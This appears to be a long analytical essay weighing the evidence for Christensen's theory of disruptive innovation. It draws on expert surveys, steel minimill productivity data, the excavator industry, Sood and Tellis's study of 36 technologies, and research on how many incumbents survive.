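A case has to pass four tests, and few cases may pass them all even if each test is fairly easy. If four unrelated elements each held in 80% of cases, only 41% of cases would have all four. Applying the same reasoning to the survey's totals gives the number of cases to expect if the elements had nothing to do with each other:

77 × (53/77) × (17/77) × (47/77) × (48/77) ≈ 4.5

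According to the experts' answers, seven cases had all the elements. That is two or three more than chance would suggest, which is too small a difference to mean much. Overshoot lowers the count the most, because only 17 cases met that condition. Without it, the number expected by chance would be about 20.

Seven of Christensen's 77 examples had all four elements of the theory, but that is not the success rate of its predictions. The first three elements describe when incumbents should be in danger, and the fourth is the predicted result, that they flounder. A test of the prediction would take the cases that met the first three and count how many of those incumbents floundered. Going by the totals in the table, there could be anywhere from 7 to 17 such cases. If there were 7, all of those incumbents floundered, as the theory predicts. If there were 17, only 41% did, compared with 62% across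 all 77 cases.

The totals show that incumbents can flounder without overshoot. Incumbents floundered in 48 cases, but only 17 cases had overshoot, so they floundered without it in at least 31.

### Other explanations for the incumbents' trouble

From the interviews, King and Baatartogtokh drew three other explanations, which they describe as rough patterns. One is legacy costs, meaning old commitments that a firm cannot escape. While trade barriers protected American steelmakers, for instance, they agreed to pensions and health care that they could not afford once the barriers fell.

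Another is a change in economies of scale, which they saw in at least 40% of the cases. Railways and refrigerated wagons let a few meatpackers near major rail hubs slaughter cattle in huge numbers and ship the beef across the country, and local butchers could not match their costs. Economies of scale later changed for bookshops too. Borders, an American chain of very large stores, needed nearly all of its customers to cover its fixed costs, so it was in trouble as soon as Amazon took some of them.

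The third explanation combines a shift in demand with the laws of probability, and King and Baatartogtokh saw it in at least 30% of the cases. For example, new highways after the Second World War created a large market for roadside food. Hundreds of chains, both old and new, entered it, and nobody knew which format would work best. If 10 established chains and 190 newcomers each had the same chance of finding the best format, a newcomer would find it 95% of the time, even though the established chains were just as capable and willing to try. Christensen counted a similar imbalance in disk drives, with 129 entrants and 17 established firms from 1976 to 1995, so newcomers would probably have made up most of the survivors by luck alone.

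Some of these explanations are compatible with Christensen's. He counts a firm's cost structure as part of its value network, so heavy pension costs could be one reason a cheap product looks unattractive to managers. Online bookselling is one of the seven cases that fit all four elements, yet an expert on it attributed the fall of Borders to the chain's fixed costs. A case can match the theory's description even when something else causes most of the harm to the incumbent. King is therefore too confident in claiming, in a later essay, that the seven cases show "conclusively" that disruption sometimes occurs.

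The interviews also gave the theory some support, as several experts described managers who had misjudged a new rival. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed boxed beef, which arrived at shops already cut up, partly because their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed. A historian of the industry said they later realized how badly they had erred. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that the theory is a useful warning about short-sighted management but a poor guide to what most firms will do, and they did not recommend discarding it.

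### How far to trust the survey

There were 79 experts for 77 cases, so one person's opinion must often have decided the result. Even so, random mistakes could not explain why only 9% of the cases passed. If all 77 cases had all four elements and the experts answered each question correctly 90% of the time, about 66% of the cases would still have passed. For only 9% to pass, the experts would have had to get almost half of their answers wrong.

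A badly framed question is more worrying, because it can push every answer in the same direction. The question about ability was whether incumbents could have made a cheaper product that was also profitable. Christensen's typical incumbent, such as Digital with the personal computer, could build the product easily but could not make enough money from it. An expert might reasonably have answered no for such a firm, and the survey would then have counted a textbook example of the theory as a case that did not fit it. One expert on printed directories such as the Yellow Pages said that in some situations the economics do not let reasonable managers respond. King and Baatartogtokh use the remark as evidence that the publishers lacked the ability to respond, but it is also close to Christensen's explanation.

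The overshoot question is also strict because it concerns most customers, while a low-end foothold needs overshoot only among some of them and a new-market foothold can start without any. A fairer count would have required overshoot at the start only in the low-end cases.

Hindsight may have made overshoot look rarer too. Experts said that users of local computer networks had kept finding ways to use the extra speed. That is easy to see decades later, but at the time many users may have had more speed than they had a use for. The experts were also giving judgments rather than measurements, and measurements may not exist for the butchers of the 1880s.

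Christensen and Raynor had picked the 77 cases themselves as examples of disruption, so a random sample of innovations would probably have contained fewer that fit the theory. They may, however, have called too many innovations disruptive. In that case, the low figure is stronger evidence against their choice of examples than against the theory, which might still work well in the few industries that meet its conditions.

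### A milder reading

Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto's business school, made a similar distinction within about a week of the study's publication. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he separated the enthusiasm of Christensen and his co-authors for finding disruption everywhere from the question of whether the theory is useful. He proposed counting the cases differently:

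- Use the first element as a filter. The theory is about well-run firms that keep improving, so the 24 cases without such firms should be dropped.
- Ignore overshoot, because a firm can serve its current customers perfectly and still get into trouble, and because nobody can easily tell when overshoot has occurred.
- Define failure more strictly, as a blow from which the firm never recovers.
- See how many of the remaining 53 cases then ended in failure.

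The published totals give a rough answer. Incumbents floundered in between 24 and 48 of the 53 cases, and in about 33 (62%) if the two elements were unrelated. That looks much better for the theory than 9%, but 62% is also the rate for all 77 cases, and Gans's stricter definition of failure would reduce it. His version also predicts less, because without overshoot it cannot identify in advance which well-run firms are in danger. Gans accepted that Christensen's cases, taken as a whole, do not fully support the theory.

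Baatartogtokh replied in the comments on Digitopoly. He agreed that "floundering" had been a difficult choice of word, but said that "failed" would have been just as inaccurate and that a diversified company can be beaten in one market and survive in others. He insisted on keeping overshoot as part of the theory, because in *The Innovator's Solution* it creates the opening for the entrant. He is right about the book, but the at least 31 incumbents that floundered without overshoot support Gans's position.

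### The replies in 2016

The following spring, the journal published *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (2016), in which Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School, the lawyer Martin Bienenstock and Ezra Zuckerman of the MIT Sloan School of Management each responded to the study. Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock rejected its conclusions. Zuckerman asked whether the theory's supporters and critics had both been stressing the wrong parts of it.

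Vázquez Sampere objected that more than 40 articles had already tested or challenged the theory, that it has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The objection about the number of experts is fair for the verdict on any single case. The objection about missing elements is weaker than it sounds, because adding a fifth requirement could not raise the number of full matches above seven. But the survey did leave out the features that make an innovation disruptive in Christensen's sense, since it did not ask whether the entrant's product started out worse or who first bought it.

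Gans gave a longer answer in *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. He granted that the data show only a weak link between disruptive technologies and the failure of established firms. He argued that many firms see the danger in time and deal with it, so the threat can be real even though the firm survives. They can invest heavily to beat the entrant, cooperate with it or buy it, or rely on an asset it lacks while they wait. Microsoft invested heavily when the Netscape web browser threatened its position in the 1990s. It set up a separate division, which had 4,500 employees by 1998, and won, but it used a lot of money and attention to do so.

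His best evidence on cooperation comes from a study he did with Matt Marx and David Hsu of more than 50 years of speech recognition start-ups. They identified technologies that were at first less accurate or had smaller vocabularies, but were cheaper or more convenient, and then improved. One was speech recognition sold purely as software instead of on special chips. Gans reports in MIT Sloan Management Review that new firms were the first to sell such technologies, as Christensen would expect. But entrants that first competed with established firms were four times more likely to switch to cooperating with them if their technology was of this kind than if it was a sustaining one. Vlingo, for example, first sold its own mobile app to show that people would accept a less accurate system that let them speak freely. It then licensed the technology, and in 2011 agreed to be bought by its rival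 Nuance.

This could account for some of the 29 cases in which incumbents did not flounder, such as those where a firm bought its challenger in time. It cannot account for the 60 cases without overshoot, because a firm's response to an entrant does not change what its customers needed before the entrant arrived. It also makes forecasting harder, because if incumbents can usually wait until a new technology has proved itself and then buy it, a forecaster who correctly identifies a disruptive technology must still work out whether the incumbent can afford the price and whether the entrant will sell.

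## Do the steel minimill and excavator cases hold up?

The expert survey usually relied on one person's judgment of each case. The evidence on steel is much better, because the US Census Bureau has collected figures on what American mills made and what they used. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015), in *Reallocation and technology*, used those records to follow the industry from 1963 to 2002. The detailed figures below come from their 2013 draft of the same title. The evidence on excavators is much thinner, and popular accounts of that industry mostly repeat Christensen's.

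### The climb from reinforcing bar to sheet

An integrated mill makes steel from iron ore. A blast furnace turns the ore, coke (baked coal) and limestone into pig iron, and a second furnace uses oxygen to turn it into steel. A minimill instead melts scrap in an electric arc furnace, which lets it operate efficiently at a much smaller size. The average integrated mill in the Census data shipped $647 million worth of steel a year, in 1997 dollars, compared with $153 million for the average minimill. According to ASM International, a society of materials engineers, North America's first minimill opened in 1964.

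Early minimills made low-quality steel, much of it rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete. In Christensen's account, the integrated companies hardly minded losing this business. Missouri S&T's *Disruptive Innovation Theory* puts their gross margin on rebar at 7% and the minimills' cost advantage at 20%. If rebar sold for $100, it would have cost an integrated mill $93 and a minimill about $74, leaving gross profits of $7 and about $26. The minimills then moved on to larger bars, rods and angle irons, and later to structural beams. Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*, a summary of Christensen's chapter, adds that integrated mills' profits grew as they gave up these products and invested in sheet steel.

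The Census figures confirm the order in which minimills moved up the market. Minimills made 24% of American hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. They moved into beams later. Nucor, the best-known minimill company, built a beam mill in Arkansas with the Japanese firm Yamato. Bethlehem Steel, a large integrated company, stopped making wide-flange beams in 1997.

Minimills were slower to gain share in sheet steel. They entered that market around 1990 and still made only about 15% of sheet steel in 1997, though their share then rose substantially. Christensen said in a talk reported by Digital Commerce 360 that minimills had come to dominate every category of steel, including sheet, but this was not yet true when *The Innovator's Dilemma* came out.

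Prices also behaved roughly as he described. Between 1982 and 1984, as minimills took more of the market for bars and ingots, the prices of those products fell by 10% more than the price of sheet. Minimills' markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making a little more steel, fell from 1.8 in 1963 to 1.1 in 2002. This competition hurt entrants too. Modern Steel Construction's *Steel Mill Roundtable* (1997) reported that Northwestern Steel & Wire, which ran one of the largest minimills, had closed its Houston mill the same year Bethlehem left the beam market.

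### How much of the productivity growth came from minimills?

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, materials and equipment. They adjusted for price differences, since a mill that sells expensive sheet would otherwise look more efficient than one that sells cheap bars. Productivity across the industry rose by 22% between 1963 and 2002, and their results divide that growth into four parts:

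| Source of growth | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Production moving from integrated plants to minimills | 23% |
| Rising productivity among minimills | 28% |
| Production moving from weaker to stronger integrated plants, including closures and openings | 30% |
| Improvement inside integrated plants | 19% |

The first two parts add up to 51%, the draft's minimum estimate of the minimills' contribution. The abstract of the published article attributes a third of the growth to the displacement of integrated plants alone, while NBER's *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), a digest of a working-paper version, attributes roughly half to it. The digest's figure may also include the minimills' own improvement.

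Collard-Wexler and De Loecker also credit minimills with the 30%, which would bring the minimills' contribution to 81%. They argue that competition from minimills closed the less productive integrated plants that made bars and left the more productive ones that made sheet. A plant that made only sheet in 1963 was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive until 2002 than one that made only bars. But the estimate for the 78 integrated plants is not quite statistically significant after adjusting for each plant's equipment and productivity, so the 81% is less well established than the 51%.

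These results support Christensen's claim that entrants started at the bottom and forced incumbents out of one product after another. They fit less well with his description of how the incumbents retreated. Bar mills closed and sheet mills survived, but individual plants hardly changed their mix of products over the 40 years, so the typical integrated mill did not switch from bars to sheet. A company could still have moved its investment from one mill to another, which would not show up in plant records.

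Productivity also rose by 24% among integrated producers, compared with 10% among minimills, and by 2002 the two groups were about equally productive. The integrated producers' retreat to sheet thus left a smaller but efficient group of integrated mills, at least for a time.

### Could the integrated companies have responded?

Some integrated steel companies appear to have made minimill technology work within their businesses, according to Census data, although Missouri S&T repeats the claim that none did. About 9% of steel firms owned both minimills and integrated plants, and they produced 43% of the industry's output. Their minimills were about 8% more productive than their integrated plants in the same year, close to the gap across the whole industry. The data do not show which kind of plant each firm had first or how it acquired the other, so some of these firms may have responded very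 late. But many large producers had access to the technology and could use it well.

Integrated steel companies were also slow to adopt continuous casting, which would have helped them serve their existing customers. In this process, a mill pours molten steel straight into a long strand instead of into separate ingots that it must reheat and roll. The Christian Science Monitor's *US mini-mills* reported in 1983 that Nucor cast all its steel this way, compared with 15% to 20% for the whole industry. According to Christensen's theory, incumbents usually lead in sustaining innovations, but continuous casting looks like an exception.

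### Labor, imports, energy and scrap

Lepore complained in *The New Yorker* that Christensen had ignored labor, though U.S. Steel had a union and most minimills did not. The Monitor reported that Nucor's nonunion workers, who earned incentive pay, made as much steel in two hours as workers at integrated mills made in six to eight. But Nucor was probably exceptional, and a comparison in tons favors a firm that buys scrap over one that must first make iron. In dollars, integrated plants shipped 23% more per worker than minimills in 1963 and about the same by 2002.

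Collard-Wexler and De Loecker doubt that unions explain the minimills' higher productivity. Wages were about 6% higher at integrated plants, which would raise total costs by only 1.2%. The productivity gap was even larger, at 18%, when they compared plants owned by the same firm in the same state, where union membership was probably similar.

Their tests count the hours employees work but leave out what companies owe retirees, so they do not settle whether old labor contracts ruined the integrated companies. In *The Basic Steel Industry*, the US Commerce Department's Office of Technology Policy named retirees and high fixed costs as special problems for integrated producers. Minimills took the business, but these legacy costs may have determined which of the old companies survived the loss.

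Imports are a weaker explanation. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker estimate that foreign competition could explain up to a third of the productivity growth, so the headline of Duke Today's *How Technological Disruption, Not Trade, Doomed U.S. Steel Jobs* (2016) goes somewhat too far in dismissing trade. But foreign competition cannot easily explain why integrated producers lost the bar market but kept the sheet market, because imports of both products rose at similar rates.

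Rising energy prices helped the minimills. The two kinds of mill paid similar prices for their inputs around 1972, but by 1982 integrated mills paid almost 20% more because they used more energy-intensive materials. Minimills' share of bars rose from 24% to 40% over the five years to 1982. Christensen's theory does not predict an oil shock, and without one the minimills' rise might have been slower.

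The minimills' 20% cost advantage was not a fixed property of the technology either. Smith (2019), in *CRU: Minimills Have a Big Cost Advantage, Right?*, compared site costs at that year's prices for scrap, ore and coal, and found minimills in the middle of the range.

### What happened to U.S. Steel?

Lepore also objected that U.S. Steel, the largest of the integrated companies, was still the country's biggest steelmaker. Raynor answered in Deloitte by comparing its revenue with Nucor's:

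| Year | U.S. Steel | Nucor |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $4.4 billion | $21 million |
| 1981 | $13.9 billion | $545 million |
| 1986 | $3.7 billion (steel only) | $755 million |
| 2012 | $19.3 billion | $19.4 billion |

Nucor's rise is remarkable, but 1986 is a poor year to judge U.S. Steel by. A labor dispute stopped work at most of the company's plants until February 1987 and badly damaged its market share, according to Wikipedia's *U.S. Steel* article. Raynor uses the 1986 figure to show how far the company had fallen but does not mention the stoppage.

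U.S. Steel made 67% of the country's steel in 1902 and 8% in 2001, but the first minimill opened more than 60 years into that period. These two figures therefore cannot show how much of the decline minimills caused.

U.S. Steel eventually adopted the newer process by buying Big River Steel, a minimill company in Arkansas. Recycling Today reports that U.S. Steel paid about $700 million for nearly half of the company in 2019 and agreed in late 2020 to buy the rest for $774 million. U.S. Steel then raised another $530 million to help double the site's capacity. It remained independent for about six decades after minimills appeared, until Japan's Nippon Steel, another large, established steelmaker, took it over in 2025.

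The industry as a whole has moved much further towards the entrants' technology. Electric furnaces made 45% of American raw steel in 1999 and 57% in 2006, according to the Recycled Materials Association's *Mini-Mills on a Roll*. By 2020 they had about 70% of production capability and integrated mills had the rest, according to a minimill executive quoted in Fastmarkets' *SSS 2020*. Capability is not the same as output, and the executive had an interest in the comparison, but the shift towards electric furnaces is clear.

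### Cable and hydraulic excavators

Early mechanical excavators used cables to move the arm and bucket. Hydraulic excavators, which appeared in the 1940s, push the arm and bucket with fluid under pressure. The first ones had small buckets and were of little use to contractors digging big holes. Their early buyers used them to dig narrow trenches for new houses and could finish a typical trench in less than an hour, according to Compound Learning, a newsletter that retells Christensen's chapter. These buyers wanted a quick, maneuverable machine and did not care about bucket size.

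Hydraulic buckets grew from half a cubic yard in 1960 to 2 cubic yards in 1965 and 10 in 1974, an average of about 24% a year. Once hydraulic and cable excavators could both handle a job, buyers began to choose by reliability. That favored hydraulics, because a cable could snap under a heavy load.

In the chapter's opening, which appears in O'Reilly's *Disruptive Technological Change in the Mechanical Excavator Industry*, Christensen writes that hydraulics "wiped out" almost all the established manufacturers. According to Shortform's *Customer-Driven Innovation in the Excavators Industry*, he counted about 30 established makers in the 1950s, of which four had successfully moved to hydraulics by the 1970s. A companion page, Shortform's *Industry Disruptors*, restates this as all but four having failed. The count doesn't establish either claim, because a firm that never mastered hydraulics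 could still have survived by selling something else.

Bucyrus-Erie, a leading maker of cable excavators, anticipated the move to hydraulics and bought a small hydraulic backhoe company as early as 1950. It then built the Hydrohoe, part cable and part hydraulic, for its existing customers rather than for the people who dug trenches for houses. The machine did poorly. This closely matches what Christensen's theory predicts, since the firm had the technology but aimed it at the wrong buyers.

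Yet Bucyrus lasted for another half century, mainly as a maker of mining machines, although it went through bankruptcy in 1994. Lepore lists trade reports that Bucyrus was buying the mining division of Terex, another equipment maker, in 2010, and that Caterpillar was buying Bucyrus later that year for $8.6 billion. One of the companies that had won in hydraulics thus absorbed the old cable maker, but paid a great deal for it. Raynor replied that Lepore had exaggerated Bucyrus's success, but he cited client confidentiality and gave no figures, so readers cannot check his claim.

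Some of the companies that won were already established manufacturers. According to University of Illinois Press' *Backlist Bop*, William Haycraft's history of the industry, *Yellow Steel*, describes how Case, Deere and Massey-Ferguson came to earthmoving from farm equipment. They count as entrants, but they already had factories and experience with heavy machines, which may have mattered as much as where they found their first customers. Haycraft also connects the fall of several American manufacturers in the early 1980s with a changing economy and the rise of Japanese competitors. These pressures came too late to explain why other makers had failed by the 1970s, but they could explain later failures that a reader might otherwise blame on hydraulics.

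### Verdicts on the five claims

| Claim | Steel | Excavators |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents kept improving their products | Contradicted in part, by the slow adoption of continuous casting | Supported, by diesel engines, electric motors and longer reach |
| Improvement overshot customers' needs | Untested | Untested |
| Entrants began with a worse product in a foothold | Supported, in rebar | Supported, in trenches for houses |
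| Incumbents could respond but had no reason to | Contradicted in part, by the large firms that owned both kinds of plant | Supported for Bucyrus, untested for the others |
| Entrants improved and incumbents lost | Supported for bars, and more slowly for sheet | Supported for hydraulics, contradicted for Bucyrus' survival |

Minimills may have been able to move into higher-grade products by meeting one fairly fixed standard after another, without integrated mills overshooting customers' needs. The products that mills shipped in 2002 were very similar to those of the 1960s, and a builder pouring concrete had never needed steel good enough for a car door. But the Census categories are too broad to rule out overshoot. They would not show, for example, whether sheet for cars had become better than carmakers could use.

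For excavators, Christensen infers overshoot from the fact that buyers stopped choosing by bucket size and started choosing by reliability. But a snapped cable is dangerous whatever the bucket size, so contractors may have wanted a more reliable machine all along and bought one as soon as hydraulic excavators were big enough for their work. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how much of a cable machine's capacity contractors were using when they switched.

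## Do new technologies usually start out worse, and do incumbents usually lose?

Christensen used steel and excavators to illustrate his theory, so even a perfect fit would not show how often incumbents fall in this way. Measuring that requires a list of new technologies chosen regardless of how they turned out. Sood and Tellis (2010) compiled such a list of 36 in *Demystifying Disruption*. Slightly fewer than half started out worse than the technology they challenged, and a rival using the new technology overtook the market's leading firm in about a fifth of cases. The figures below are from this working paper; *Marketing Science* published the final version as Sood and Tellis (2011).

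### How the sample was built

The technologies come from seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. Sood and Tellis wanted a mix of old and young markets, each with at least two technologies, and some overlap with earlier research. They did not pick the markets at random, but they included every technology ever sold in each one, even those that never got beyond a niche.

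They define a technology as a distinct scientific principle, as they did in a 2005 article. By this definition, an incandescent bulb and an LED are different technologies, while long and compact fluorescent lamps are the same one. Every disk drive from 14 inches to 1.8 inches also uses the same technology, magnetic storage. The study therefore tests Christensen's theory on larger and rarer changes than the ones he based it on.

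For each market, Sood and Tellis chose one main measure of performance, such as light per watt for lamps or dots per square inch for printers. They searched technical journals, company reports and museum records to find each technology's best product in each year. They followed each technology for about 50 years on average.

A technology attacks from below if it performs worse than the dominant technology on the main measure when it first goes on sale, and from above if it performs better. An attack from below is close to what Christensen means by a disruptive technology. But the study does not record whether the first buyers were a neglected group or whether the dominant technology already performed better than its customers needed.

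"Disruption" can then mean any of three outcomes:

- Technology disruption: the new technology overtakes the dominant one on the main measure.
- Firm disruption: a firm using the new technology gains a larger market share than the largest firm using the old one. If the leading firm itself becomes the leader in the new technology, there is no firm disruption.
- Demand disruption: products using the new technology outsell those using the old one.

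One outcome can occur without the others. Incandescent bulbs, for example, dominated lamp sales for decades after more efficient lamps appeared. Sood and Tellis left demand disruption out of their statistical model because in their data it came at about the same time as firm disruption or soon after.

### Did the new technologies start out worse?

Seventeen of the 36 technologies (47%) started out performing worse than the dominant technology. Twenty overtook the dominant technology on performance at some point, and eight of those also led to firm disruption. The other 16 did neither. The 18 technologies introduced after 1960 overtook the dominant technology more often than the 18 older ones and also led to more firm disruption. So although some recent technologies may not have had time to succeed, this does not seem to explain the low numbers.

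A technology that overtook another on performance did not always keep its lead. Two kinds of lamp, arc-discharge and gas-discharge, overtook each other more than once. Gas-discharge lamps hardly improved for almost 20 years, then improved enough to regain the lead. Most of the technologies advanced in bursts like this, with long pauses between them. Someone who extrapolated from gas discharge's flat period would have dismissed it too early, which is a problem for any forecast that assumes two technologies will improve steadily until one overtakes the other.

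The new technologies were also rarely cheaper than the dominant technology at first. Only two of the 17 that initially performed worse cost less, as did only two of the 19 that initially performed better. This contradicts the common description of disruptive products as cheaper, though which product is cheaper can depend on whether buyers compare total price or price per unit of performance. In 1981 a 5.25-inch drive cost a third less than an 8-inch one but four times as much per megabyte.

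If Christensen is right, entrants should introduce most of the technologies that start out worse, and incumbents should introduce most of those that start out better. Sood and Tellis found neither pattern. Entrants introduced eight of the 17 technologies that started out worse and 11 of the 19 that started out better, and neither share differs significantly from half.

### Who caused the firm disruptions?

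Sood and Tellis stress that entrants attacking from below caused only 25% of firm disruptions. That sounds damaging to Christensen, but it matters how many technologies were of this kind in the first place. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Who introduced it, and how it started | Technologies | Led to firm disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant, worse | 8 | 2 |
| Entrant, better | 11 | 1 |
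| Incumbent, worse | 9 | 3 |
| Incumbent, better | 8 | 2 |

Entrants attacking from below introduced 22% of the technologies and caused 25% of the firm disruptions, so they did about as well as everyone else. They caused two firm disruptions in eight attempts, compared with one in 11 for entrants whose products started out better. Christensen would expect that difference, because incumbents have every reason to compete when a new product is better and their customers want it. But the difference could easily be due to chance.

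The paper's other headline figure is that entrants attacking from below caused only 8% of technology disruptions. This figure is less informative because the paper counts a disruption when a technology gets ahead on performance, which gives a large advantage to technologies that start out ahead.

Incumbents introduced five of the eight technologies that led to firm disruption. An incumbent here is any firm already selling in the market, however small, so a minor incumbent could still overtake the leader. The firm that introduced a technology did not always profit from it. Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung used them to become the market leader.

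Under this definition, some powerful companies are also entrants, so not every entrant is a start-up. RCA, which Christensen describes as an incumbent that misjudged the transistor, counts as an entrant in lighting because it had not sold lamps before it introduced an LED in 1971.

### What did the hazard model find?

These counts ignore how long each technology had been on sale and how quickly it improved. To take account of both, Sood and Tellis estimated a hazard model. A hazard is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened already. Their equation for firm disruption, with the less important terms left out, is:

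log (hazard) = effect of time on the market − 3.02 if an entrant introduced it − 2.60 if it started out worse + 0.35 if it started out cheaper + 1.33 × improvement over the past year

Because the equation uses logarithms, each term multiplies the hazard. A lower price raises the hazard by about 42%. The hazard falls to about 5% of what it would otherwise be if the technology comes from an entrant, and to about 7% if the technology starts out worse. The model also includes firm size, which had no significant effect, and the order in which technologies entered the market.

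Sood and Tellis acknowledge that their result for price favors Christensen. They estimate that a lower price also raises the hazard of technology disruption, by about 13%. In a later summary of the research for managers, they add that price mattered less than quality and that expensive technologies succeeded when they were superior (Sood and Tellis, 2014).

The model has too little data to support such precise estimates. It estimates the effects of six characteristics from only eight firm disruptions, and the finding on price depends on the four technologies that were cheaper at first. Its estimate that the hazard of firm disruption is about 20 times as high for incumbents' technologies as for entrants' is also far more extreme than the counts. Incumbents' technologies led to firm disruption 29% of the time and entrants' technologies 16% of the time, a gap that chance alone would produce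 more than 40% of the time.

Technologies that started out worse led to firm disruption more often than those that started out better (five of 17 cases compared with three of 19), but the model estimates an effect in the opposite direction. Adjusting for other characteristics can legitimately reverse a difference like this, but with so few disruptions the reversal is weak evidence. Sood and Tellis also could not test Christensen's claims about combinations, such as an entrant with a product that starts out worse, because the model failed to produce a solution when they added such combinations.

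They also tested the model's predictions by removing one technology at a time, estimating the model from the other 35 and predicting the outcome for the one removed. Using only the information available when a technology first went on sale, the model identified five of the eight that led to firm disruption and raised false alarms for eight of the 28 that did not. When it predicted that a leading firm would fall, it was right in five of 13 cases, or 38%, which is better than the 22% of all technologies that led to firm disruption. But always predicting "no firm disruption" would have been right for 28 of the 36 technologies, compared with the model's 25.

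### Who introduces radical innovations?

Tellis and Rajesh Chandy had earlier studied whether established firms leave radical new products to outsiders. For *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), they started with 49 kinds of consumer and office goods that each sold more than a million units in 1994. They listed the most important innovations in each since 1850 and looked up which firm first sold each one. Three experts rated how different each innovation's technology was and how much more the product offered customers. Fifty-three innovations with reliable records scored high enough on both to count as radical.

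Incumbents, meaning firms that were selling the previous generation of the product, introduced 47% of them. The total hides a sharp change over time:

| | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Radical innovations | 30 | 23 |
| First sold by an incumbent | 27% | 74% |
| First sold by a firm with more than 2,500 employees | 17% | 74% |

Chandy and Tellis suggest that products had become too complex for most small firms to develop, and that large companies had split themselves into divisions with more freedom to innovate. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, set two divisions to compete at designing new products, each with its own research and factories. One result was the first analog quartz watch, in 1969.

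They also point out that large firms never made up more than a quarter of one percent of American manufacturers, so these firms introduced far more than their share of the innovations. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of size, because almost none of the small manufacturers were trying to make watches or copiers. A fairer comparison would include only firms that tried to develop the new product, but failed attempts seldom leave records.

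Chandy and Tellis's finding that incumbents introduced most of the recent radical innovations is consistent with Christensen's theory. They selected innovations that offered customers much more than before, and Christensen found that established drive makers led in the most difficult technologies when their customers wanted the result. The study does contradict the idea that incumbents cannot produce anything radical, but Christensen did not hold that idea. It is stronger evidence against popular versions of the theory in which any big technical change favors outsiders.

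When one incumbent introduces a new technology, other incumbents can still miss it or be hurt by it. The quartz watch was an incumbent's innovation, but it badly hurt another incumbent. A leading Swiss rival of Japan's Hattori-Seiko introduced quartz watches late, when its position was already much weaker. The first dry copier also came from an incumbent, Haloid (later renamed Xerox), a medium-sized company that already made photographic copiers. Kodak, a much larger incumbent in the same business, had turned the technology down.

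### How many incumbents survive?

The economic historian Leslie Hannah found that 48% of the largest industrial companies of 1912 had disappeared by 1995, whatever the cause. That is about 0.8% a year. At that rate, a group of 17 such companies would lose two or three in 19 years.

Sixteen of Christensen's 17 disk drive makers were gone by 1995, after 19 years. That looks much worse than Hannah's result, but the two used different measures. Christensen counted a company as gone once it had failed or sold its drive business, while Hannah counted only companies that disappeared entirely. Control Data, for instance, sold its drive business to Seagate but continued as a company.

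Three choices can change a survival rate even when everyone agrees about what happened. They are which firms count as incumbents, how long the researcher follows them, and whether a firm that another company buys has survived. Suppose 20 invented firms sell a product when a new technology arrives, and five of them have most of the sales:

| Firms followed | Years | Still independent | Sold to another firm | Closed | Survival rate if a sale is a failure | Survival rate if a sale is survival |
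|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 10 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 85% |
| All 20 | 25 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 30% | 75% |
| The five largest | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| The five largest | 25 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% | 100% |

One researcher could report that 30% of incumbents survived and another that all of them did. The 60% in the first row and the 30% in the second both correspond to losing about 5% of the firms each year, so the drop does not mean that conditions got worse. The sale of a firm is the hardest outcome to classify. The price would often show whether the firm was healthy or failing, but most counts of survivors leave it out.

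Even a carefully defined survival rate must be compared with a baseline to show whether a new technology harmed incumbents. Suppose 40% of incumbents fail in the decade after the technology arrives. It probably did little harm if 38% of similar firms fail in an ordinary decade, but a great deal if only 10% do. Comparing incumbents with entrants instead shows which group was the safer investment. If 60% of entrants fail in the same decade, incumbents were still safer.

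In disk drives, 84% of the firms that entered between 1976 and 1995 failed, compared with 94% (16 of 17) of the established firms. That difference could be due to chance. If each established firm had faced an 84% risk of failure, there would still have been about a one in four chance that at least 16 of them failed. The entrants also had less time in which to fail, so their failure rate would probably be higher if both groups were compared over equal periods.

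More recent research has not produced a simple survival rate either. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, conclude that disruption is frequent but far from certain when a new technology arrives. Old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, so managers do not have to choose between them and can look for customers who use both. Sood and Tellis saw this in printers, where dot-matrix machines found a niche and stayed on sale alongside laser and inkjet ones.

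An incumbent has more time to respond when an old technology lasts, but it may not use that time well. The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Tellis wrote or co-wrote all of them. They share his approach of reconstructing the history of whole product markets, so any weakness in that approach could affect them all.

### Which incumbents survive?

A better technology is seldom enough to make a product succeed. The company also needs complementary assets, the other things required to sell the product profitably, such as factories, a sales force, repair staff or a trusted brand. Incumbents often have these already. If the new technology requires the same assets, an incumbent can survive for a while even if its version of the technology is inferior.

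Typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, are the best-known example. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows their makers from 1886 to 1990. The industry went through three radical changes, from machines that cast letters in hot metal to machines that formed them with a laser. Established makers sometimes prospered and were sometimes displaced. They invested in the new technologies but often developed worse machines than entrants did, so too little spending on research does not explain why they were sometimes displaced.

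The incumbents' sales and service networks and proprietary fonts helped protect them. A newspaper that had always used one maker's typeface would have to change its appearance if it bought a rival's machine, however good the machine was. Even a newcomer that hired engineers to solve its technical problems could not quickly build a library of typefaces that printers already knew and wanted.

The main explanations for the disk drive makers' delay are Christensen's, which stresses the customers who discourage an incumbent from building the new product, and Igami's, which stresses the profits it would lose on the old one. Complementary assets matter later, after the incumbent has decided to build the new product. They can make up for a late start or a poor design, and they may be one reason experienced drive makers sold more after entering a new market, as King and Tucci found.

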